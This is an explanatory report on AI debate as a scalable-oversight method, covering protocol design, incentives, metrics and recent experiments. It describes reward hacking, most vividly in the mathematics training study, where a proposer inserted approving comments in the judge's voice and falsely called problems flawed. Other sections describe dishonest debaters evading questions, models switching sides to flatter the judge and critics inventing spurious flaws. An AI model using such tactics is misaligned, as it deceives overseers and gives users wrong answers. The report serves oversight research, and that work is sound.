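# Proposer, opponent and judge in AI debate: how the rules of a debate shape its incentives

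## What a debate protocol is and what it is meant to reward

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model and who decides which of them won. The method is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways for a weaker party to supervise a stronger one.

The underlying problem exists among people too. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, an account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson. Such a contract rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of improving a model after its initial training, has the same problem. The model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more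 of it. If a judge who makes mistakes sets the reward, the model can learn to cause those mistakes. Debate adds a second expert with a reason to point them out.

### The game and its central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original rules in *AI safety via debate*. Two players see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each player tries to maximise its probability of winning, and one can win only if the other loses.

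The 2018 paper's running example is a question about where to go on vacation. One player answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first player objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The players follow a single line of objections to a point the judge can assess, instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. If the first player switches to Hawaii halfway, they have conceded that they could not defend Alaska against Bali. A short exchange can therefore stand in for a very large tree of possible arguments, an idea the paper makes precise with an analogy to complexity classes.

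All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this assumption about the judge and the debaters as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another. If it holds, they hope training will settle on two players who both try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, could see the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% when the pixels were random to 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

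Debaters who write sentences can lie, unlike debaters who can only reveal pixels. When Barnes and colleagues had people debate tricky physics problems in free text, the honest side did not win reliably, even when the judges were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed the subject. In one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice varied in density, and the dishonest debater replied by asking what "varying" meant and adding another question. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time and concluded that informal debate would not achieve this, so it turned to stricter rules. This is one reason why the details of a protocol (the full set of rules on roles, turns, endings and payoffs) get so much attention.

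In the 2018 version, both players give an answer. In several 2026 experiments, only one model, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, while the other, the opponent, examines that answer and usually attacks it. The judge's verdict on the proposer's answer then determines both models' rewards. The two roles are also called Alice and Bob, generator and critic, or, in one theoretical protocol, prover and estimator.

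### Zero-sum rewards, equilibria and dominant strategies

A reward is zero-sum when whatever one player gains the other loses. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled the judge eight times on each debate and gave the proposer a reward of r, the share of votes in its favour, and the opponent 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. These rewards add up to one, so "constant-sum" is the stricter term, but the difference doesn't change which strategies earn the most reward.

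Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward. If both players can win, they have a reason to collude on a pair of consistent lies. A zero-sum rule removes that reason, but it rewards persuasion. Because the payoff doesn't depend directly on truth, any advantage for honest play has to come from how judges respond to arguments.

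The table below shows how that could work, using invented numbers. The first figure in each cell is the probability that the judge sides with the proposer, which is also the proposer's reward. The second is the opponent's reward.

| | Strong critique | Weak critique |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest proposer** | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| **Dishonest proposer** | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.05 |

A strong critique is the opponent's dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more than a weak one whatever the proposer does. It earns 0.30 instead of 0.10 against an honest proposer, and 0.80 instead of 0.05 against a dishonest one. Honesty is not dominant for the proposer. It earns more than lying when the critique is strong (0.70 instead of 0.20) but slightly less when the critique is weak (0.90 instead of 0.95), perhaps because an invented answer can look tidier than a true one. An honest proposer and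 a strong critique are still an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

If the 0.95 were lowered to 0.85, honesty would become dominant for the proposer as well. If the 0.20 rose to 0.75 because the judge could not follow the refutation, the equilibrium would move to a lying proposer, even though the opponent was doing its best. The central claim of 2018 is in effect a prediction that this value, in the lower-left cell, will be low. In the upper row, the opponent gains 0.20 by attacking a correct answer, so the rule that rewards it for exposing lies also rewards it for talking the judge out of the truth.

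Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, describes the proposer's aim as finding the answer that survives the strongest critique. If J(a, c) is the judge's score after answer a and critique c, the opponent picks c to minimize J, and the proposer picks a to make that minimum as large as possible. In the table, the minimum is 0.70 for honesty and 0.20 for dishonesty, so the proposer chooses honesty.

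That reasoning assumes an opponent who reliably finds the strong critique. Irving and colleagues worried that this assumption could fail during training. Both players might learn to be honest and, with no lies left to refute, forget how to refute them. One player could then go back to lying and win for a while. In the table, this is a move into the right-hand column, where lying pays. If honesty were dominant, the move would do no harm, because the proposer would do worse by lying in either column.

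Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol in which honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides. If the claim is correct, the proposer can win whatever the opponent does (completeness). If the claim is incorrect, the opponent can win with overwhelming probability whatever the proposer does (soundness). An earlier protocol, built to cope with obfuscated arguments (dishonest arguments that an opponent cannot efficiently refute), is sound only in the sense of a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution of a game in which one player commits first and the other responds. Every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the opponent has to find it, and it may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues consider dominant strategies much more stable and tractable to train for, though this is a practical judgement and not a theorem.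 Their proofs also treat human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no to each question. Whether real judges come close to that is still an empirical question, as it was in 2018.

### Training a model and checking an answer

The 2018 proposal uses debate as a training method. Models play many debates and learn from the verdicts, and after training they can answer without debating. Kenton and colleagues followed this plan on mathematics problems. They trained one model to play both debating roles, kept a weaker judge fixed, and used the correct solutions only to measure the results.

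A debate can also serve as a check when someone needs to decide whether to believe an answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this use with debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Human judges picked the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, an improvement that still left many errors. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

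The two uses call for different evidence. In a checking experiment like this one, a prompt tells the debaters to argue, and no reward changes them afterwards. Such an experiment can show that transcripts help a judge, but not how the debaters would change after thousands of rounds of being rewarded for winning. The work of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* falls between the two uses. They train no models, but ask whether a judge's verdicts would be accurate enough to serve as rewards. They also point out that group discussion among models, settled by majority vote, is a different technique from debate before a judge, although it is often called debate too.

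Both uses need a baseline for comparison, usually consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. In many versions, the judge may ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges have done worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy left human judges about where they began (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training, while training consultants produced no such gain.

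However, consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who hears both sides will naturally do better than one who half the time hears only the wrong side. Elasky and colleagues therefore preferred open consultancy, in which the model defends an answer it produced itself, so that any benefit of debate has to come from the opponent and not from no longer forcing the model to lie.

### Measures of success

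Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth, is the most obvious measure, but it is easy to misread. If the proposer answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a judge who accepts every answer without checking it scores 70%.

Two other statistics give a low score to the judge who accepts everything. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two scores, one for spotting correct answers and one for spotting incorrect answers. Each score combines how many of those answers the judge finds with how often it is right when it claims to have found one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures the correlation between verdicts and truth on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts that carry no information. The judge who accepts everything gets a macro-F1 of about 0.41 and, by the usual convention, an MCC of 0. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges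 agree with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because it detects judge hacking whether the judge starts accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whatever the judge decided. Arcadia Alignment maintains that this is the measure that matters for training, and arguably it is, since users will receive the trained model's answers and may never see a debate. Proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls. Suppose that training raises the proposer in the example from 70 correct answers to 85, while the opponent learns to persuade the judge to reject 40 of those 85. Even if the judge also rejects all 15 wrong answers, its accuracy falls to 60%. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel training experiment by Wells and colleagues with roughly this result, in which the proposer's accuracy increased as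 the opponent exploited the judge with spurious critiques.

The reward is the least reliable of these numbers. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer with no opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. Arcadia Alignment saw the same pattern on programming problems without any training. When it sampled up to 20 solutions and kept the one the judge preferred, the win rate rose and accuracy fell.

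Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that what matters for incentives is how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Judge accuracy, even when tallied honestly, does not measure this. In their counterexample, a model picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so this judge would be right more than 90% of the time while providing no oversight.

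Their agent score difference measures this. The protocol runs twice, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the false answer in the second. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one because they come from separate runs, and a persuasive model may get 0.8 for either answer. A judge who always believes the model gives 1 in both runs, so the difference is zero. The two runs produce the same transcript only when two identical debaters speak simultaneously, and the measure then reduces to a form of judge accuracy.

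The reported results use squared errors instead of logarithms, so the score is twice the gap between the two probabilities, on a scale from −2 to 2. On 100 grade-school problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format. Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, well below the 1.24 of a judge who heard no arguments. A consultant gained 14 to 18 percentage points by being right, and a debater gained about 70. Debate beat the unaided judge by only 7 to 9 points, and that was on easy problems with models that are now old. The measure also relies on the assumption that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like one that has chosen to deceive.

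## Who decides which side each debater argues

Most debate experiments up to 2024 assigned each model an answer to argue for. A debater with an assigned answer can increase its reward only by arguing better, while a debater that picks its own answer can also do so by picking a better one. This difference matters to anyone who hopes debate will train models to answer correctly.

### Four ways to allot the sides

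With assigned sides, the experimenter takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and gives one answer to each debater. The debater with the incorrect answer is rewarded for making the judge believe it, and would lose the round by admitting the error. Usually the same model plays both debaters, so half of the speeches it is rewarded for defend a false answer. The benefit of assigning sides is a clean test, because exactly one side is right and a judge who guesses scores 50%.

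Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, introduced "open debate", in which one debater chooses an answer to defend and the other must defend the alternative. The paper calls them the protagonist and the antagonist, which correspond to the proposer and the opponent in this report. When choosing, the proposer has a reason to pick an answer that will hold up against the opponent's arguments. Once it has chosen, it still earns its reward by defending that answer, even if the answer is wrong. If the proposer is right on 80 of 100 questions, the opponent has to argue for a false answer 80 times, and more often as the proposer improves.

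A third possibility is that each debater gives its own answer, as in the vacation example in "AI safety via debate" (2018). The answers may then both be right or both be wrong. If only one debater can win and both answers are wrong, a debater only has to make its own answer look better than the other. If the judge can accept both answers or reject both, and each debater's reward depends only on the verdict on its own answer, a debater gains nothing by exposing the other's mistake. The debaters could then collude, which a zero-sum reward is meant to prevent.

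In some debates, the proposer produces an answer and the opponent only evaluates it. A proposer with a wrong answer earns its reward by hiding the flaw, while the opponent earns its reward by finding it and doesn't need to supply another answer. An opponent that must always object has to invent flaws in correct answers, so some protocols let it agree.

The way sides are assigned also changes the judge's task. When the two debaters defend the only two possible answers, the judge knows that one answer is right and has to decide which. In the last two arrangements, every answer presented to the judge may be wrong.

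### Consultancy with an assigned answer

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues assigned each debater a side. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The team generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most convincing.

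In consultancy, one copy argued once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one. The team capped transcripts at 900 words in both protocols, so that judges in one would not simply have more to read. Judge accuracy came out as follows:

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human judges** | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| **Model judges** | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The consultancy column depends heavily on the even split between right and wrong answers. With that split, a judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between how often it accepts the consultant's answer when the answer is right and how often it does so when the answer is wrong. The model judges' accuracy of 54% therefore means they were only 8 percentage points more likely to believe a consultant who was right than one who was wrong. For the human judges, the difference was 56 points. A judge who believed every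 consultant would score 50%, however much the consultants knew. Judge accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, but rose when they made debaters more persuasive.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, rather than assigning one by coin toss. This is closer to how people use experts, since they don't decide at random what an expert must say. In training, the consultant picks an answer and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that the judge gives to that answer. After training, the user takes the answer that the consultant picks.

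Letting the consultant choose its answer could work even if it has no interest in the truth. Suppose the best case for the correct answer would convince the judge to a degree of 0.8, and the best case for the incorrect answer 0.6. A consultant that knows this picks the correct answer every time because its case is more convincing. If the experimenter assigns the answers instead, a judge that accepts anything above 0.5 accepts both cases and is right half the time. To do better, the judge would have to know that the case for a correct answer should score above 0.6. If the two numbers were swapped, a consultant that chooses would pick the incorrect answer every time, while the judge would still be right half the time with an assigned consultant. Open consultancy therefore magnifies any advantage or disadvantage the truth has with this judge to the same extent.

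Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when judges are erratic. In his model, the convincingness of each case varies at random around an average that is slightly higher for the truth. For example, with averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a judge who compares the two cases picks the true one only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the random part does best by choosing the truth every time. Open consultancy also has an advantage on problems that need a long calculation, because the consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for the result. A consultant assigned a side would find half the time that the result contradicted the side it had to argue.

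The model assumes that each case is as convincing beside the other as it is alone, which Roger himself called somewhat unrealistic. A commenter on the post thought this assumption removed the whole point of debate. Someone could write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational, and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who reads only one of them may accept it, but in a debate the judge has to compare the two.

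A researcher involved in the earlier experiments defended the coin toss for a different reason. With even odds, a judge cannot score well just by deferring to a model that is usually right, so it is much easier to see how much the judge learned from the arguments. The researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline, but said it should be compared with open debate, since a model trained by debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. Roger accepted this last point. Assigned consultancy is therefore useful for measuring how much a judge learns from arguments, but it is a poor guide to whether debate is better than the alternatives someone might actually use.

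### Arguing well for a wrong answer

Another weakness of assigned sides is that the experiment needs a model that can argue competently for something false. In 2024, a group at New York University tried to find out whether debate could help people with no programming experience answer questions about code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. The group ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges had already taken part in the experiments of Khan and colleagues.

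In the first pilot, GPT-4-Turbo argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could tell they were wrong. One question depended on how many sentences in "Hello world" begin with the word "I", and the consultant defending the answer 1 resorted to a metaphorical reading of the code. In another case, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. For the second pilot, the researchers chose harder problems and switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying. They removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps, but it still blundered, for example by claiming that 14 is less than 5.

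The group dropped the project in that form because the models would not argue well enough for the wrong answer on easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on hard ones. The judges did well even in consultancy, so the experiment had not created the situation the researchers wanted to study, in which a capable adviser misleads a layperson. For that reason, they did not count the result as evidence against debate. The problem also affects other work with assigned sides. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had trained all their debaters to be honest, among other things, and that this may handicap whichever one has to lie. If so, debate looks safer in such experiments than it would be with a model that lies well.

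Training can make up for some of this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. At a given turn, they sampled two speeches defending the same answer, played out the rest of the debate from each, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that answer. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%.

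Because both speeches in each pair defended the same answer, the training could only teach the model to argue for an answer, not to choose a better one. The change in how the debater argued was encouraging, since it quoted 96% more words from the story than before training. The trained consultant quoted less, although that drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

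The experiment also separated the effects of two things the judge lacks in assigned consultancy, the case for the other answer and the chance to hear each side respond. The researchers first retrained the judge to expect a consultant to be right half the time, because an untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant in 72% of cases. With a single consultant, the retrained judge was right 68% of the time. Averaging its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72%. It was right 75% of the time when it read both consultants' speeches together and 77% in a real debate. Much of debate's lead in this experiment therefore came from showing the judge the case for both answers, since seven of the nine points appeared before either side had replied to the other.

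### Letting a debater choose

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and open sides on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The tasks included reading, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

With assigned sides, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task, but they did not always do better than when they answered alone. Debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On the text questions without a hidden passage, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, both did worse than they had alone. The advantage that Khan and colleagues found over an unaided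 judge may therefore depend a good deal on the debaters having a story the judge could not read.

For the open comparison, the team reused the existing debates. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then labelled as proposer the copy that had argued for Gemini's answer. They selected consultancies in the same way. The proposer therefore never chose an answer in order to earn a reward. Because the transcripts were the same, overall accuracy in open debate was bound to be almost the same as in assigned debate.

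What the relabelling could show was how judges treat a model that argues for what it takes to be true. Open consultancy gave higher judge accuracy than open debate on questions with a hidden passage and about the same accuracy on the rest. When the proposer was wrong, however, judges noticed far more often in debate. In exchange, they accepted somewhat fewer correct answers. An invented example shows how similar accuracies can hide this difference. Suppose that the proposer answers 100 questions and gets 80 right:

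| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers accepted (of 80)** | 76 | 68 |
| **Wrong answers accepted (of 20)** | 16 | 9 |
| **Judge accuracy** | 80% | 79% |

Consultancy is slightly ahead on accuracy alone. But a consultant's answer wins approval 95% of the time when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, a difference of only 15 percentage points, compared with 40 in the debate column. Debate would therefore give a model in training a much stronger incentive to answer correctly, which makes it the better protocol for training in this example. The actual results also favor debate, though none of these models were trained on the verdicts.

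A model that is free to choose its side may not choose the one it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed consistent. Before a debate or consultancy, they told a model that the judge's values clashed with its own view and asked which side it wanted to defend.

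When given a description of the judge, all four models frequently switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, as one would expect of debaters trying to win. Without the description, they rarely did. Claude and Gemini switched more often when they would face no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face one, so the prospect of an opponent did not reliably keep the models to their views.

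The models won more often when they defended what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is rather weak evidence, because the questions have no correct answers and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to favour the same side of a question whoever was arguing. In one debate format, its verdicts on a given question agreed about 85% of the time. If the debaters' beliefs resembled the judge's, as is likely for models trained on similar material, some of their advantage came from arguing for the side the judge already favoured.

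### When both debaters are wrong

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako let each debater choose its own position because they don't want to train models to deliberately argue for wrong positions. The judge could rule that both debaters had won or that both had lost.

GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were programming problems, which the researchers marked by running tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples. In one format, two debaters each wrote a solution and argued about both. In the other, a single proposer wrote a solution and an opponent examined it. The researchers compared each format with consultancy using the same number of solutions, both with ordinary speeches and with the best of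 four attempts at each speech, which made 16 conditions in total. Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, a judge that saw only the solutions did as well or better.

The results were worst when two copies of GPT-5-mini debated programming problems. The judge, GPT-5-nano, endorsed incorrect solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions, 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was correct 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts it had given without arguments, and debate changed 21%. About three quarters of the changes after debate were for the worse.

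Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to how a debate looks to the judge. When two confident debaters each answer the other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. That conclusion was always correct in the 2024 experiments, because the rules assigned the correct answer to one debater in each pair. Those experiments therefore could not have revealed a judge's reluctance to reject both. When debaters choose their own answers, both can be wrong, and this reluctance leads judges to accept wrong answers. It does the most harm on questions that the stronger models cannot solve, where supervision matters most.

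There are two reasons to be careful with the 90% figure. Both copies of GPT-5-mini solved the problem in 82% of the programming debates, so both were wrong in at most 18%. More seriously, Elasky and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming benchmark had inflated the figure. When two sound solutions fail a broken test, a judge who endorses them is right but is scored as wrong. These faults can't fully explain debate's worse results, because debate also did worse than consultancy on the puzzles, which have a single correct grid. With one proposer and ordinary speeches, GPT-5-nano was right on 78.0% of puzzles after consultancy and 72.6% after debate.

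Two wrong debaters cannot explain every loss either. Only eight of the 16 conditions had two solutions, so at least three of the 11 losses occurred with a single proposer, where the judge had one answer to accept or reject. A judge too easily persuaded by argument would explain those losses as well, and Elasky and Nakasako regard the judge as the bottleneck.

Debate beat consultancy in only one condition, which also had a single proposer. On the puzzles, when each of GPT-5-mini's speeches was the best of four attempts, accuracy rose to 80.1% after debate and fell to 75.0% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako see this as a hint that training debaters might reverse their results, but call the idea speculative. Training can also change the proposer's answer, which stays fixed when only the best speeches are selected.

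## Training a proposer against an opponent paid to refute it

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a series of runs in which a proposer learned to solve mathematics problems while an opponent was rewarded for refuting its solutions.

Every debate in the main runs follows the same steps. The proposer reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The opponent reads the problem and the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the private reasoning, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The votes determine the rewards, which are r for the proposer and 1 − r for the opponent.

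In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain that they would keep only the proposer's first answer. The critique and the verdict exist only to produce a reward, so the design's success depends on how it affects that answer.

### The answer that survives the strongest critique

The proposer's aim, as explained earlier, is to find the answer that survives the strongest critique. With J(a, c) as the probability that the judge accepts answer a after critique c, this is a max-min problem:

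max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

The table below uses invented numbers to show when this favours the truth. Each figure is the probability that the judge accepts the answer.

| | Correct answer | Polished wrong answer | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | 0.70 | 0.80 | Wrong, by 0.10 |
| **Good critiques** | 0.60 | 0.30 | Correct, by 0.30 |
| **Unfair critiques** | 0.20 | 0.10 | Correct, by 0.10 |
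| **Unfair critiques that discriminate less** | 0.20 | 0.25 | Wrong, by 0.05 |

With no critique, a proposer that maximizes its reward learns to write polished wrong answers. Good critiques reverse this incentive because they greatly reduce a wrong answer's chance of being accepted and barely affect a correct one's. In the third row, the judge unfairly rejects the correct answer four times out of five, but it rejects the wrong answer even more often, so the proposer still gets more reward for being right. The judge is about as harsh in the last row, but there the proposer again gets more reward for being wrong.

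The proposer's training therefore depends more on how the answers rank than on how often the judge accepts them, which is why proposer accuracy can rise while judge accuracy falls. Training algorithms of this kind typically sample several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that scored above average. If critiques lowered every attempt's score by the same amount, training would reinforce the same attempts as before. In the example, the wrong answer starts 0.10 ahead, so critiques have to lower its score by over 0.10 more than they lower the correct answer's for the correct answer to rank higher.

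The level of acceptance has an indirect effect, because low levels leave less room for a gap. With eight independent votes per answer, it would take about five times as many comparisons to detect the gap of 0.10 in the third row as clearly as the gap of 0.30 in the second. If the judge rejected everything, there would be no gap for the proposer to learn from.

Elasky and colleagues found some evidence that critiques can have the helpful effect. They tested programming problems and logic puzzles without training any models. On three of their five pairings of debater and judge, adding an opponent cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers stayed roughly flat. That is a small step toward the second row of the table. On the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. However, the opponent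 in these experiments was free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. An opponent trained for thousands of rounds to lower J may lower it for correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### The main comparison

To imitate a developer that uses an existing model to train its successor, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's weights stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students, and the team set half of them aside for validation. The judge solved 66.70% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

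The same model played both the proposer and the opponent, with a different prompt for each role. For each problem, the training program picked one turn at random and played the debate once up to that point. It then sampled several versions of that turn, continued the debate from each one to a verdict, and updated the model on that turn alone. About half of the training therefore went into solving problems and half into criticizing solutions. The team also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable.

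For comparison, the team trained a proposer with the same judge but no opponent. In a third arrangement, an answer checker replaced the judge and rewarded the proposer only for a correct final answer. This shows roughly how accurate the model could become with perfect supervision. The table gives the highest accuracy each arrangement reached on the validation problems.

| | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
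|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge, no opponent** | 0.7263 | 0.7174 | 3 |
| **Judge and opponent** | 0.7474 | 0.7369 | 4 |
| **True labels** | 0.7730 | 0.7585 | 1 |

Debate gained 2.11 percentage points over the proposer without an opponent, and true labels gained 4.67. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, which is 2.11 divided by 4.67.

The percentage is uncertain because it rests on a single run with true labels. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one percentage point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 0.9987 probability that debate really has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to all fail.

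The results after the peak are probably more important. Accuracy declined with further training when there was no opponent, but levelled off when there was one. A developer who has the correct answers could stop training at the peak. But debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, so the developer can't see the peak and is likely to train past it.

The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts track the truth, followed a similar course, falling steadily when the proposer had no opponent and holding up for much longer when it had one. Kenton and colleagues claim on this basis that debate reduces reward hacking, which they define as a fall in MCC during training. They suspect that this reduction also explains the higher peak, because the proposer has longer to learn correct mathematics while the judge still rewards it.

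The proposer had a slower learning rate and spent half its training in the other role, so it would also have taken longer to discover how to fool a judge. This may explain some of the delay in hacking, but slower learning alone seems less likely to explain the higher peak.

### What the players learned

The proposer without an opponent fooled the judge with obvious tricks. It began writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent, all of them favourable. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

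One of these solutions was for a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has finished letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2⁷ or 128 combinations, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. It never considered that the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or that the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the combinations gives 704. The proposer wrote a series of approving reviews of its own work, with remarks such as "Easy win", and the judge repeated its argument and accepted 128.

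A one-sentence critique could have exposed that mistake. With an opponent, the proposer stopped writing such reviews, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

The opponent learned two main tactics. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often persuaded the judge. It also quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, but this won only a few of the eight votes and rarely a majority.

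Two debates from the second half of training show the design working as intended. In one, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression. It found a bound on one of the quantities involved, assumed that the quantity could reach it, and calculated its answer from there. The opponent replied in well under 100 words that no valid numbers reach that bound, and the judge ruled against the proposer. In the other, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and had separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The opponent claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Kenton and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how often debates go this way.

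Because both players may improve at once, one cannot tell from the opponent's win rate whether either is still improving. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of one player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The opponent improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. They saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which players forget how to refute lies and lying starts to win again. But they only compared versions within 5% of each other, so they might have missed a slower cycle.

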